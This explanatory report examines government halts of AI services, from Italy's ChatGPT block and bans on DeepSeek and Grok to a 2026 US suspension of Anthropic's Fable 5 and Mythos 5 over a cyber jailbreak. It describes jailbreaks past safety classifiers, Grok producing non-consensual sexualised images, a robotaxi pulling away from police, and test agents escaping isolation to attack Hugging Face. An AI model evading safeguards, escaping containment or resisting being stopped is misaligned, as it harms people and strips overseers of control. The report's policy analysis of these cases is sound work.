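Programmers were among ChatGPT's keenest early users, and many share their code publicly on GitHub. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) uses GitHub records to compare about 8,200 programmers in Italy, Austria and France on the Monday and Tuesday before Italy's block and the Monday and Tuesday after it. Among programmers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of releasing a new version of some software on a given day fell by 1.2 percentage points in Italy relative to the other countries, roughly half the usual chance of about 2.4%. The effect had disappeared by Wednesday.

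This result is fragile. Releases are so rare that the margin of error for the fall runs from about 10% to about 90%. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change, nor did releases by programmers who listed no organisation.

The same economists replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which followed more than 36,000 programmers in Italy, Austria, France and Spain over four working days before the block and four after it. They found no significant change in the share of Italian programmers who produced something on a given day, but Italians became about a third less likely to close an "issue", a bug report or request on a project's to-do list.

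Less experienced programmers (those who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later) seemed to do better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something during the first two working days of the block, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that beginners had been losing time to answers they could not tell were wrong. They cite a study in which ChatGPT got 52% of 517 programming questions wrong and readers missed the errors 39% of the time.

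The improvement in quality is better supported than the increase in quantity. The increase in quantity is no longer significant at the 5% level after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The less experienced group was also active in about 16% more hours of the day. Some of the extra output may have come from working longer, though people who produce more will also be active in more hours.

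Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, and matched the Italians to foreign programmers with similar records. The Italians' output, measured by new projects, code updates and proposed changes, fell by 6.4% during the block. It fell by 15.2% for the newest quarter of users and did not change significantly for the rest.

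The two studies disagree even about the same few days. Bonabi and colleagues estimate that output fell by 7.9% in the first week, but Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall fall from Monday to Thursday of that week. The studies used different comparison countries and defined "less experienced" differently, as the newer half of users in one and the newest quarter in the other. Their main measures also differ. If a programmer made two updates in a day instead of five, Bonabi and colleagues would count a large fall, while Kreitmeir and Raschky's main results would show no change. Applying both measures to the same programmers, with the same comparison countries, would show which choice reverses the result.

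The weekly estimates in *Beyond Code* also don't show a clear, steady loss. The fall shrank to 2.9% in the second week and 0.7% in the third, then grew to 7.4% in the fourth. The fourth week included Tuesday 25 April, a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. The study adjusts for the number of working days, but not for people who also took the Monday off.

In the same paper, code reviews and discussions rose 9.6% above their earlier level when ChatGPT returned, but they had not fallen significantly during the block. This is puzzling, because they should have fallen if ChatGPT was responsible for the increase.

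### Why the disruption was short

Italians immediately started looking for ways around the block. On 3 April, the first working day of the block, Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. The increase faded over the next three days. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated the increase by using data from other EU countries to predict how much Italians would have searched without the block. They also found about 9% more users of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to a network that hides a user's location.

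The first paper attributed the two-day fall in releases to the time programmers spent finding a way back to ChatGPT. The searches fit this explanation, since they fell as releases recovered. But they don't show how many people succeeded, so we can't calculate e, the share of use that continued by evasion. OpenAI could have estimated e well by counting accounts with Italian phone numbers that began connecting from abroad after 31 March.

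Bonabi and colleagues argue that evasion of the ban did not distort their results, because they found similar effects in the first week alone, when they assume few people had VPNs. But searches for VPNs peaked that week, which makes this assumption doubtful. If many Italians kept using ChatGPT, the true effect of losing it was larger than the study's estimate.

Programmers also had legal substitutes. GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool that ran on OpenAI's technology, stayed available in Italy, as did Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Output fell by 5.2% on projects in programming languages that Copilot fully supported and by 8.5% on projects in other languages. Some programmers switching to Copilot could explain the difference, but it is small enough to be chance. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) reports that most users who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in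 June 2026 moved to a slightly weaker model from the same company.

ChatGPT was also only four months old. Few people had rebuilt their work around it, and those who had could postpone some tasks for a few days. Blocking an AI model that writes most of a company's code would probably cause a far greater loss per day, so the Italian figures are a poor guide to B, the legitimate benefit lost, in a halt today.

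### Financial analysts and share prices

Many employers forbid VPNs on their networks, so people in large organisations may have found the block harder to avoid. Bertomeu and colleagues studied financial analysts, who forecast companies' profits. They identified analysts in Italy by the country codes of their office phone numbers, then compared them with foreign analysts who followed the same Italian companies. This is a good design because news about a company reaches both groups. During the block, analysts in Italy became about 11% less likely to issue a forecast for a given company in a given month.

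*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, also reports that forecasts became less accurate. The researchers checked analysts' reports with AI-detection software and found that analysts in Italy used AI less during the block. The effects were larger for analysts whose earlier reports looked more like AI writing. Italian holidays in April would not explain this pattern, though they could explain some of the missing forecasts.

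Bid-ask spreads also widened for Italian shares. In the paper's 2023 version, they widened less for companies with many foreign shareholders, who could still use ChatGPT. The researchers conclude that the block made it harder for investors to understand companies.

Their estimate of the damage to share prices is much less convincing. During the block, shares in Italian companies in the industries most exposed to generative AI, such as information and professional services, did about 9% worse than expected from a comparison with less exposed companies and with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. A company's share price reflects many years of future profits, so losing access to a new chatbot for four weeks could hardly lower it by 9%. The researchers found no rebound in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and suggest that investors had become worried about future regulation. Unrelated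 bad news for a few large Italian companies could have had the same effect. The Italian market as a whole did not move significantly.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek became popular worldwide, the Garante asked the Chinese companies behind the chatbot what personal data they collected and where they stored it. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On 30 January the Garante ordered them to stop processing Italians' data immediately, and set no end date for the order. The app had already disappeared from the Italian app stores.

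South Korea's privacy regulator chose a narrower measure. From 15 February 2025, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app there, but people who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The data included the text users typed into the chatbot, which went to an affiliate of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. DeepSeek said it had stopped sending this text on 10 April, and downloads resumed on 28 April under a revised privacy policy.

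The Korean measure covered little of the existing use, but it produced a specific change that the regulator could check. It is also better evidence of reduced harm than Italy's conditions for ChatGPT, because sending private text to another company was itself part of the harm.

DeepSeek's model was also open-weight, so people could run it on their own computers or through a company in Europe. This would be a serious gap in a ban meant to stop dangerous answers, but it may be an improvement under a privacy ban, because someone who runs the model at home sends nothing to DeepSeek. The relative harm of the substitute, r, would then be close to zero.

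### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, including children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026, and Malaysia blocked it the next day. Malaysia's regulator said X had responded to its earlier notices mainly by pointing to tools that let users report abuse. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, after X promised further safeguards.

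Italy's regulator took the milder step of warning people who used Grok, ChatGPT and Clothoff, a service for making fake nude images (Garante Privacy, 2026). A warning leaves the product unchanged but reminds users that they may be breaking the law themselves.

On 9 January, the day before the first block, X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it said the account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes, even for subscribers. By then, the British media regulator had opened an investigation and California's attorney general had announced another.

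The changes reduced the number of images from the public account, but the separate Grok app remained a problem. Reuters reporters tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves and colleagues, and told it that the people shown had not agreed to the edits. It produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 in late January. The fall from 82% to 67% could easily be chance with so few requests. The tests were also run in Britain and the United States, so they are weak evidence of what Indonesians or Malaysians could make when access returned.

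### Did the blocks change the products?

The case that a block had a direct effect is strongest for ChatGPT in Italy. To regain access to the country, OpenAI made the changes the Garante had listed and met its deadline. But OpenAI was also under pressure from France, Spain and Germany, which announced their own investigations during the four-week block, so it had reason to fear losing much of Europe.

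The timing of the restrictions on Grok suggests that the wider threat of regulation prompted them. The company first restricted Grok before any country had blocked it, and did so again while authorities in much larger markets were considering action. The blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia may have helped, but if the company had cared only about those two countries, it could have changed Grok only there.

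DeepSeek changed its practices for South Korea but did not accept that Italian regulators had authority over it. A block gives a government leverage only if the company wants to return and can afford the changes the government demands. Privacy notices and objection tools cost OpenAI little compared with losing Italian users. A government that demanded a retrained model might have waited much longer for OpenAI to comply.

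Regulators could directly measure a block's effect on harmful output by sending the chatbot the same test requests each day, from the blocked country through a VPN and from several other countries. If harmful answers fell everywhere on the day the company announced a change, the block would have been useful because it prompted that change. If they fell only in the blocked country after access returned, the company would have fixed the product only there, leaving users elsewhere exposed.

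## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American company Anthropic to keep foreigners from using its two newest AI models, and Anthropic switched them off everywhere for 19 days. Users therefore could not get round the halt by appearing to be in another country. Italians could try this with a VPN during Italy's block on ChatGPT, because the service stayed open elsewhere.

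### One model, two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic therefore gave it only to selected organisations for defensive security work, through Project Glasswing. Fable 5 was the public version, with much stronger safeguards.

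One of the main safeguards is a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that might help a cyberattack. An older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked requests instead. As a safety margin, Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many harmless requests too.

A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards. A minor jailbreak unlocks answers inside the safety margin, which are unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of it. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said that making any model fully resistant to jailbreaks was probably impossible.

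### From release to return

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic, found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Amazon reported this to Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to raise it with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so the same day.

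| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department's order reaches Anthropic at 5:21 pm Washington time, and Anthropic disables both models |
| 26 June | The department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
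| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The order required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had 90 minutes to comply, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

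According to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. Companies had relied on three of the department's published opinions, which implied that using software over the internet was not an export. One of the order's two legal grounds concerns military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia, but the order applied to foreigners from every country. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it.

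American officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. As late as 27 June, *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that it was unclear what steps this required. Italy's regulator, by contrast, published its nine conditions for ChatGPT within two weeks of its order.

### Two accounts of the order

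David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave the government's side the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had issued the order "reluctantly" after Amodei refused. An official quoted in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) said Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

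Anthropic replied that the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. People close to the matter said agencies within the Commerce Department had tested and approved the model days before launch, according to a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. If so, the department reversed its own assessment within about a week, and other companies have less reason to rely on its approval.

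The two sides also disagree about what happened in the hours before the order. The newsletter The AI Daily Brief summarises Politico's reporting on three calls between Amodei and senior officials. Amodei argued that the jailbreak was specific and did not point to a broader one. The officials cited a National Security Agency review of Amazon's findings as proof of the danger and urged him to withdraw the model. He asked for more time and information, and declined to commit to withdrawing it. The White House describes the order as a last resort after hours of requests. Anthropic says that nobody asked it for anything and that it received no details of the threat.

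The government may also have feared that China was involved. According to Fortune (2026), the news site Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a different version, in which the group had gained access to Mythos and might use it to build a copy.

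Anthropic could have checked the first version, because it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. The model had been public for three days when the order arrived, so the records should still have been complete. A published search of them would be the best evidence of whether anyone had used the technique to attack a target.

The second version would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5. A jailbreak of Fable 5's safeguards was a poor reason to take Mythos 5 away from vetted organisations, because they already had the same model with fewer safeguards. A suspicion that the wrong people had gained access to Mythos 5 would have been a much better reason.

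### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Anthropic tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Several weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the code for exploiting one of the vulnerabilities.

In the bookkeeping formula, this puts r, the relative harm of the substitute, close to 1. The order did not apply to GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7. If every attacker who lost Fable 5 could do the same work on another model, then d and r were both 1, the halt prevented no harm from this technique, and its only daily effect was B, the loss to legitimate users.

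Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching this result, but it named the models, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the tests. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, told the Financial Times that the government should expect models from OpenAI and Google to have similar capabilities. Hoefer adds that at least one security researcher who saw the underlying work considered it defensive research, not a jailbreak. The National Security Agency's review is the main evidence on the other side, but outsiders cannot assess it from the brief descriptions in the press.

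The government has a better case if it was worried about future jailbreaks. Around the time of the launch, Xander Davies, who leads attack testing at the UK's AI Security Institute, said his team had made "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the team got malicious answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several malicious steps with software tools.

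A universal jailbreak could give anyone much of what Mythos 5 can do, and no other public model would fully replace it, so the relevant r would then be far below 1. Anthropic said on 30 June that nobody had yet found such a jailbreak, although testers had spent thousands of hours looking before the launch and were still trying.

If officials were worried about a universal jailbreak, though, the fix that ended the halt was too narrow. Fable 5 came back with the same underlying model and a new classifier aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. A better condition for restarting would have been that outside experts, including Davies's team, test the model for a fixed period and extract no more from it than an agreed limit.

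### What programmers lost

Hua measured how the halt affected programmers, using public records on GitHub. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can add a line to a pull request (a proposed change to a software project) with the name of the model used. Hua followed 297 programmers whose pull requests named Fable 5 during the three days it was available, and compared them with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5.

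Before the halt, 82.3% of the first group's pull requests listed Fable 5. During the halt, 74.6% listed Opus 4.8 and 0.9% still listed Fable 5, probably because of labels left over from earlier work. Evasion was therefore close to zero, as we would expect when a company switches off a model that runs only on computers it or its partners control.

These percentages cover only pull requests with a line crediting Claude. Such requests made up 16.5% of the group's pull requests in Fable 5's first three days and 6.7% during the halt. The share was also 6.7% before Fable 5's release, so there is little sign that these programmers abandoned Claude. But Hua could not see which tools, if any, they used for the rest of their work.

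Losing Fable 5 made little visible difference. The share of pull requests merged within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to it, with an uncertainty range of −1.4 to +4.3. The programmers also kept opening pull requests at about the same rate, averaging 4.8 a day before the release, 5.0 during the halt and 5.2 after access returned.

The merge rate is a weak measure of how useful the model was, because programmers mostly approved their own work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% of those merged (accepted into a project) were merged by the person who opened them, and 90% of the sample had no approval from anyone else. Half of all merges came within 30 minutes. A merge shows that the programmer considered the work finished, but not that the code was good or that the model had saved time. The merge rate also had little room to improve, since it was already about 92%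 during the halt.

Companies that require a colleague to review every change could provide better evidence by comparing how many corrections reviewers asked for, and how long each change took, before, during and after the halt. If reviewers found more faults in work done with Opus 4.8, the true loss was larger than Hua's estimate.

The study estimates part of B, the legitimate benefit lost, but not the harm avoided. We can also infer little from it about suspending a longer-established model, because hardly anyone could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days.

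After Fable 5's return, only 26.9% of the group's labelled pull requests named it. This low share has several possible explanations. Many subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 until 7 July and had to pay extra afterwards. Anthropic had also just released another model, Sonnet 5. One programmer, whose label did not name a model, accounted for about 28% of the labelled pull requests, and without those Fable 5's share would have been about 37%. Some programmers may also have lost trust in a model that could suddenly become unavailable, but the other explanations are simpler.

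### Cyber defenders and allies

The people who defend computer systems probably lost more. Earlier in June, Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations, many of which were testing how it could help them find and repair weaknesses. On 14 June, more than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government to lift its ban. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026).

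Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that defenders have a limited time to prepare before attackers fully use the most advanced AI, and that the halt shortened it. This is plausible, but the size of the loss is unknown. Glasswing partners could estimate it by comparing how many serious vulnerabilities they found and fixed each week before, during and after the halt. The loss of Fable 5 probably mattered less to defenders than the loss of Mythos 5, because Fable 5's classifiers already sent many security questions to Opus 4.8, which stayed available.

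Defenders outside the United States waited longer. The letter of 26 June let the organisations on an attached list use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to expand access for its partners abroad.

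The British politician Tom Tugendhat said dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight. A spokesman for the European Commission, which had only recently gained access to the models, said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. Toner thought export controls were badly suited to the problem, because they kept the models from foreign governments just when allies were supposed to be using the models to strengthen their defences.

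The halt may also cause a lasting loss of credibility, K in the formula. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, argue that it showed allies the United States can cut off a model without notice and usually without compensation, a risk that had been only theoretical. They compare it with satellite navigation, where the mere possibility that the American government could deny other countries its GPS signal in a crisis helped persuade Europe to build its own system, Galileo. After the Fable order, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

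CEPA, a think tank, says that European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, think that trust will be hard to repair even though the government reversed its decision. They accept that there was a serious argument for the order, since a model like Mythos could help an enemy attack banks and infrastructure if its safeguards failed. These are early judgements about a loss of trust whose effects would take years to appear. The best evidence of it would be a fall in the American share of foreign governments' new AI contracts, without a similar fall in the American share of their other software contracts.

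### Did customers move to a Chinese model?

Within days of the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it advertised as available across borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser see the announcement as a response to the American order. The order may have affected the timing and advertising, but Z.ai can't have built the model in a few days.

*Quantitative Analysis* tried to measure how many customers switched, using traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Anthropic's share of this traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's launch to 17.6% in the last full week of June. The analysis reports that GLM models' share rose from zero in the first half of June to 6.7% by the end of the month, and concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

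The zero contradicts the analysis's own daily figures, which show the older GLM-5.1 handling about 63 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day in early June, or about 1.8% of the total. The later weekly shares match the traffic of GLM-5.2 alone, so the analysis seems to have left out GLM-5.1. If we count both models, GLM's share rose from about 1.8% to about 7.2%.

That is still a large increase, but a cheap new model with good reviews would have attracted customers anyway, and it launched too close to the order for us to separate its effect from the order's. Anthropic's peak share was also partly due to Fable 5. In the week before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's share was 19.1%, or about 4.6 trillion tokens. In the last week of June, Anthropic handled 5.63 trillion, over a fifth more, so the figures don't show customers leaving in large numbers.

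OpenRouter could produce much better evidence from the same records by comparing customers who used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June with similar customers who did not. If the halt drove people to GLM, the first group should have moved to GLM-5.2 more often.

### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique from Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic did not say how many more, or how often the old classifiers had blocked the technique, so we can't weigh the added protection against the additional harmless requests blocked.

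Anthropic's fix may prevent very little harm, because Fable 5 passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own tests had shown that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities. If Anthropic was right that the jailbreak was minor, the fix mainly moved these requests from one model to another and gave programmers more false alarms.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. This is reassuring about Fable 5 but weakens the case for the halt, since it means the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place on 12 June.

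Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and to report serious jailbreaks quickly. It offered staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic had already cooperated on testing for nearly two years, so the halt can explain only the increase. A legal expert had told Bloomberg Government that such aggressive action might discourage companies from cooperating at all. In the first weeks they cooperated more, and OpenAI agreed to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 when the administration asked. But a company that fears a sudden ban also has a reason to be less open about its weaknesses.

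Another result was a programme through which anyone can report a cybersecurity jailbreak of Fable 5. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* calls it markedly more transparent than usual, because researchers don't have to sign a secrecy agreement and can warn other developers about the same flaw. However, the programme doesn't pay researchers or cover jailbreaks for other dangers, such as biological weapons. Such a programme would not alone have prevented the June dispute, because Amazon did report its finding to Anthropic, and the two sides disagreed about how serious it was.

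### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic published a draft scale for settling such disagreements soon after Fable 5 returned. It had worked on the scale with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 to CJS-4 (CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor adds up scores for four properties:

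| Property | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It needs skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second attempt |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find | It is already public |

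If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 whatever its other properties. Assessors can raise the final level if the scores seem to understate the danger, but they can't lower it.

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw shortly before that would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, because every security scanner now detects the flaw.

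By Anthropic's tests, the jailbreak that led to the halt would also have been rated CJS-0. To dispute that score, officials would have had to name something that Fable 5 did and other models could not. That would have been a more useful argument than one about whether the technique counted as a jailbreak.

Hoefer calls this the incremental-risk approach, because it is based on what a model adds to the tools attackers already have. The alternative is to restrict any model with a sensitive capability, even if other models have it too. The incremental approach avoids burdening companies and their customers for no benefit. But a capability can't be taken back once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof of a new danger may act too late. The alternative is also easier for officials to apply, since they don't need to know what every other model can do.

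Another weakness of the draft scale is that assessors judge each new model against a standard that includes the models released before it. If several companies release slightly stronger models in turn, every jailbreak could score low while the total danger grows. Assessors could guard against this by also comparing each model with the tools available on a fixed earlier date.

The draft also does not specify which level would justify withdrawing a model. Anthropic has promised to begin protective measures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but these could be much milder than withdrawal. Hoefer thinks the main thing missing from American policy is a published rule connecting test results to restrictions.

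### Could negotiation have done the same?

According to Anthropic, Amodei joined the first call with officials at about 1:15 pm, about four hours before the order. No company could have built and tested a good fix in that time. Security experts told the Financial Times that such a fix takes weeks of research and development, and Anthropic's new classifier was ready within 18 days of the order.

Negotiation would therefore have left Fable 5 open to a known jailbreak for two or three weeks. If r was close to 1, this would have done almost no harm. If Chinese hackers were already using the jailbreak for something that other models could not do, negotiating might have been reckless, but the public knows of the suspicion that they were only from anonymous reports.

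Officials could also have tried a milder measure first. Anthropic can widen the safety margin of its classifiers, so it could have offered to send almost all security-related requests to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready. This would have annoyed programmers and might have missed some disguised requests, but everyone else could have kept using Fable 5. Mythos 5 could have stayed available to vetted American organisations throughout, since the government approved that arrangement two weeks later.

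The halt did give Anthropic a strong reason to fix the jailbreak quickly. Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor, and without an order it might have decided that a fix was not worth the extra false alarms. OpenAI's agreement to limit GPT-5.6 is weak evidence that a request alone is enough, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that argued.

The government would probably have gotten the same classifier and similar promises on testing if it had sent Anthropic a written demand with a deadline of two or three weeks, and ordered a halt only if Anthropic missed it. This would have kept most of the pressure on Anthropic and spared users most of the loss. Anthropic's internal records could help show whether this is right. If engineers had begun work on a fix when Amazon first reported the jailbreak, the order added little. If the company had already decided to leave the jailbreak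 alone, the government can argue much more convincingly that only a halt would have changed the company's mind.

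## Who can order an AI system stopped, and how often it happens

The Commerce Department used an export rule to stop Fable 5 in June 2026. No American law on AI gives officials the power to halt a running system. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) examined how often anyone stops a harmful AI system and which laws around the world allow it.

### How often someone stops a harmful system

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms and near misses that held 1,480 incidents in May 2026. Perez set aside 80 to develop the method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. The models classified each incident by whether AI was central to the harm, what had stopped the system, if anything, and whether a stop would have been possible. Perez dropped 187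 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

In 972 of these incidents, or 80%, nothing stopped the system. Private organisations made 76 of the 241 stops, as when Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 within a day of its racist posts. Government agencies made 58, courts 41, and platforms or cloud providers 34. Automatic cut-offs inside the system made only 32. That number is probably too low, because a cut-off that works often prevents the harm that would have put the incident in the database.

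The result also depends on when a harm counts as over. Under Perez's rules, withdrawing a system after a completed harm is not a stop. One shopping centre docked its security robots days after one hit a child, so that case counts as "no stop". But Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, after one of its cars killed a pedestrian, counts as a stop. Counting Uber's case as "no stop" too would make the no-stop share slightly higher.

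The two models' answers about what had stopped the system matched in about 80% of incidents, but their answers about whether a stop was possible matched in only about 60%. Perez settled some differences personally and others by fixed rules, and resolved the remaining doubts against the article's argument. Resolving them the other way would raise the no-stop share to about 86%. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult incidents where the models' answers had matched, and changed the answers for five.

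The 80% figure therefore describes the database fairly reliably, but it is a poor estimate for AI harms in general. The database contains only reported incidents, mostly recent and highly visible ones, and a list of things that went wrong will tend to contain few successful stops. It also doesn't record where users went next, so it can't be used to determine whether the 241 stops reduced harm overall.

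### Missing powers and missing technology

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the legal authority or the technology was missing. Perez did not classify any stop as impossible.

COMPAS, a program American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend, is an example of missing authority. Courts could have stopped using it at any time, but no institution had the job of reviewing and withdrawing it after researchers documented its errors. A 2016 Tesla crash is an example of missing technology. The car, which was on Autopilot, drove under a lorry that its cameras could not distinguish from the bright sky.

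Overall, Perez found that authority was missing in 506 of the 632 incidents, or 80%. The share varied greatly with the type of harm and with how independently the system acted:

| Incidents | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| *By type of harm* | | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
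| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| *By type of system* | | | |
| Tools that do not act on their own | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agents, which act over several steps with little supervision | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The overall 80% depends heavily on one coding rule. If the harm came from AI-generated content spread through platforms, such as a deepfake, the models had to classify authority as the missing element, because the main thing missing was a legal duty to remove the content. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Perez accepts that nobody can reliably screen out such content in advance, so one could argue that technology was missing instead. If we reclassify those 249 cases, the share missing authority falls from 80% to about 41%. For non-physical harms, the share would still be at least 43%, about twice that for physical harms.

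The row for agents covers only 35 incidents, and 23 of the 30 that lacked technology involved vehicles or robots. Only six involved software agents, so we can learn little from the data about stopping an agent that writes code or makes payments.

Someone stopped the system in 32% of incidents involving agents and 18% of those involving tools that do not act on their own. This may be because regulators find it easier to act against a driverless car, which needs a permit, than against a program that makes fake pictures. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022.

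### Four questions about any stop

Perez thinks the term "kill switch" makes stopping sound like an engineering problem. Someone also has to decide who may use the switch and when. The four questions in this table have simple answers for an escalator and difficult ones for an AI agent:

| Question | Escalator | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What can people interrupt? | The moving steps, with one button | The model, its tools or the computers it runs on, each with only partial effect |
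| Who may do it? | Anyone present | Often unclear, and different companies control different parts |
| On what evidence? | A visible danger | Test results and records that experts may dispute |
| Whose knowledge counts? | Anyone's | Mainly the developer's |

People may not use a stop button even when it is marked. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station in Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps. People passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later.

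Perez lists six places to intervene when stopping an AI agent: the model, the agent's connections to tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips, and the power supply. If a company stops the model, other systems may still carry out instructions that the agent has already sent. If it shuts down the agent's server, someone can restart the program elsewhere. None of these steps reverses a completed payment, and the same is true of a trading firm's kill switch.

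In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected the intrusion first and stopped it on its own systems, but it didn't know where the attack came from and couldn't stop the agents elsewhere. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days later.

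### Seven of forty laws, standards and frameworks

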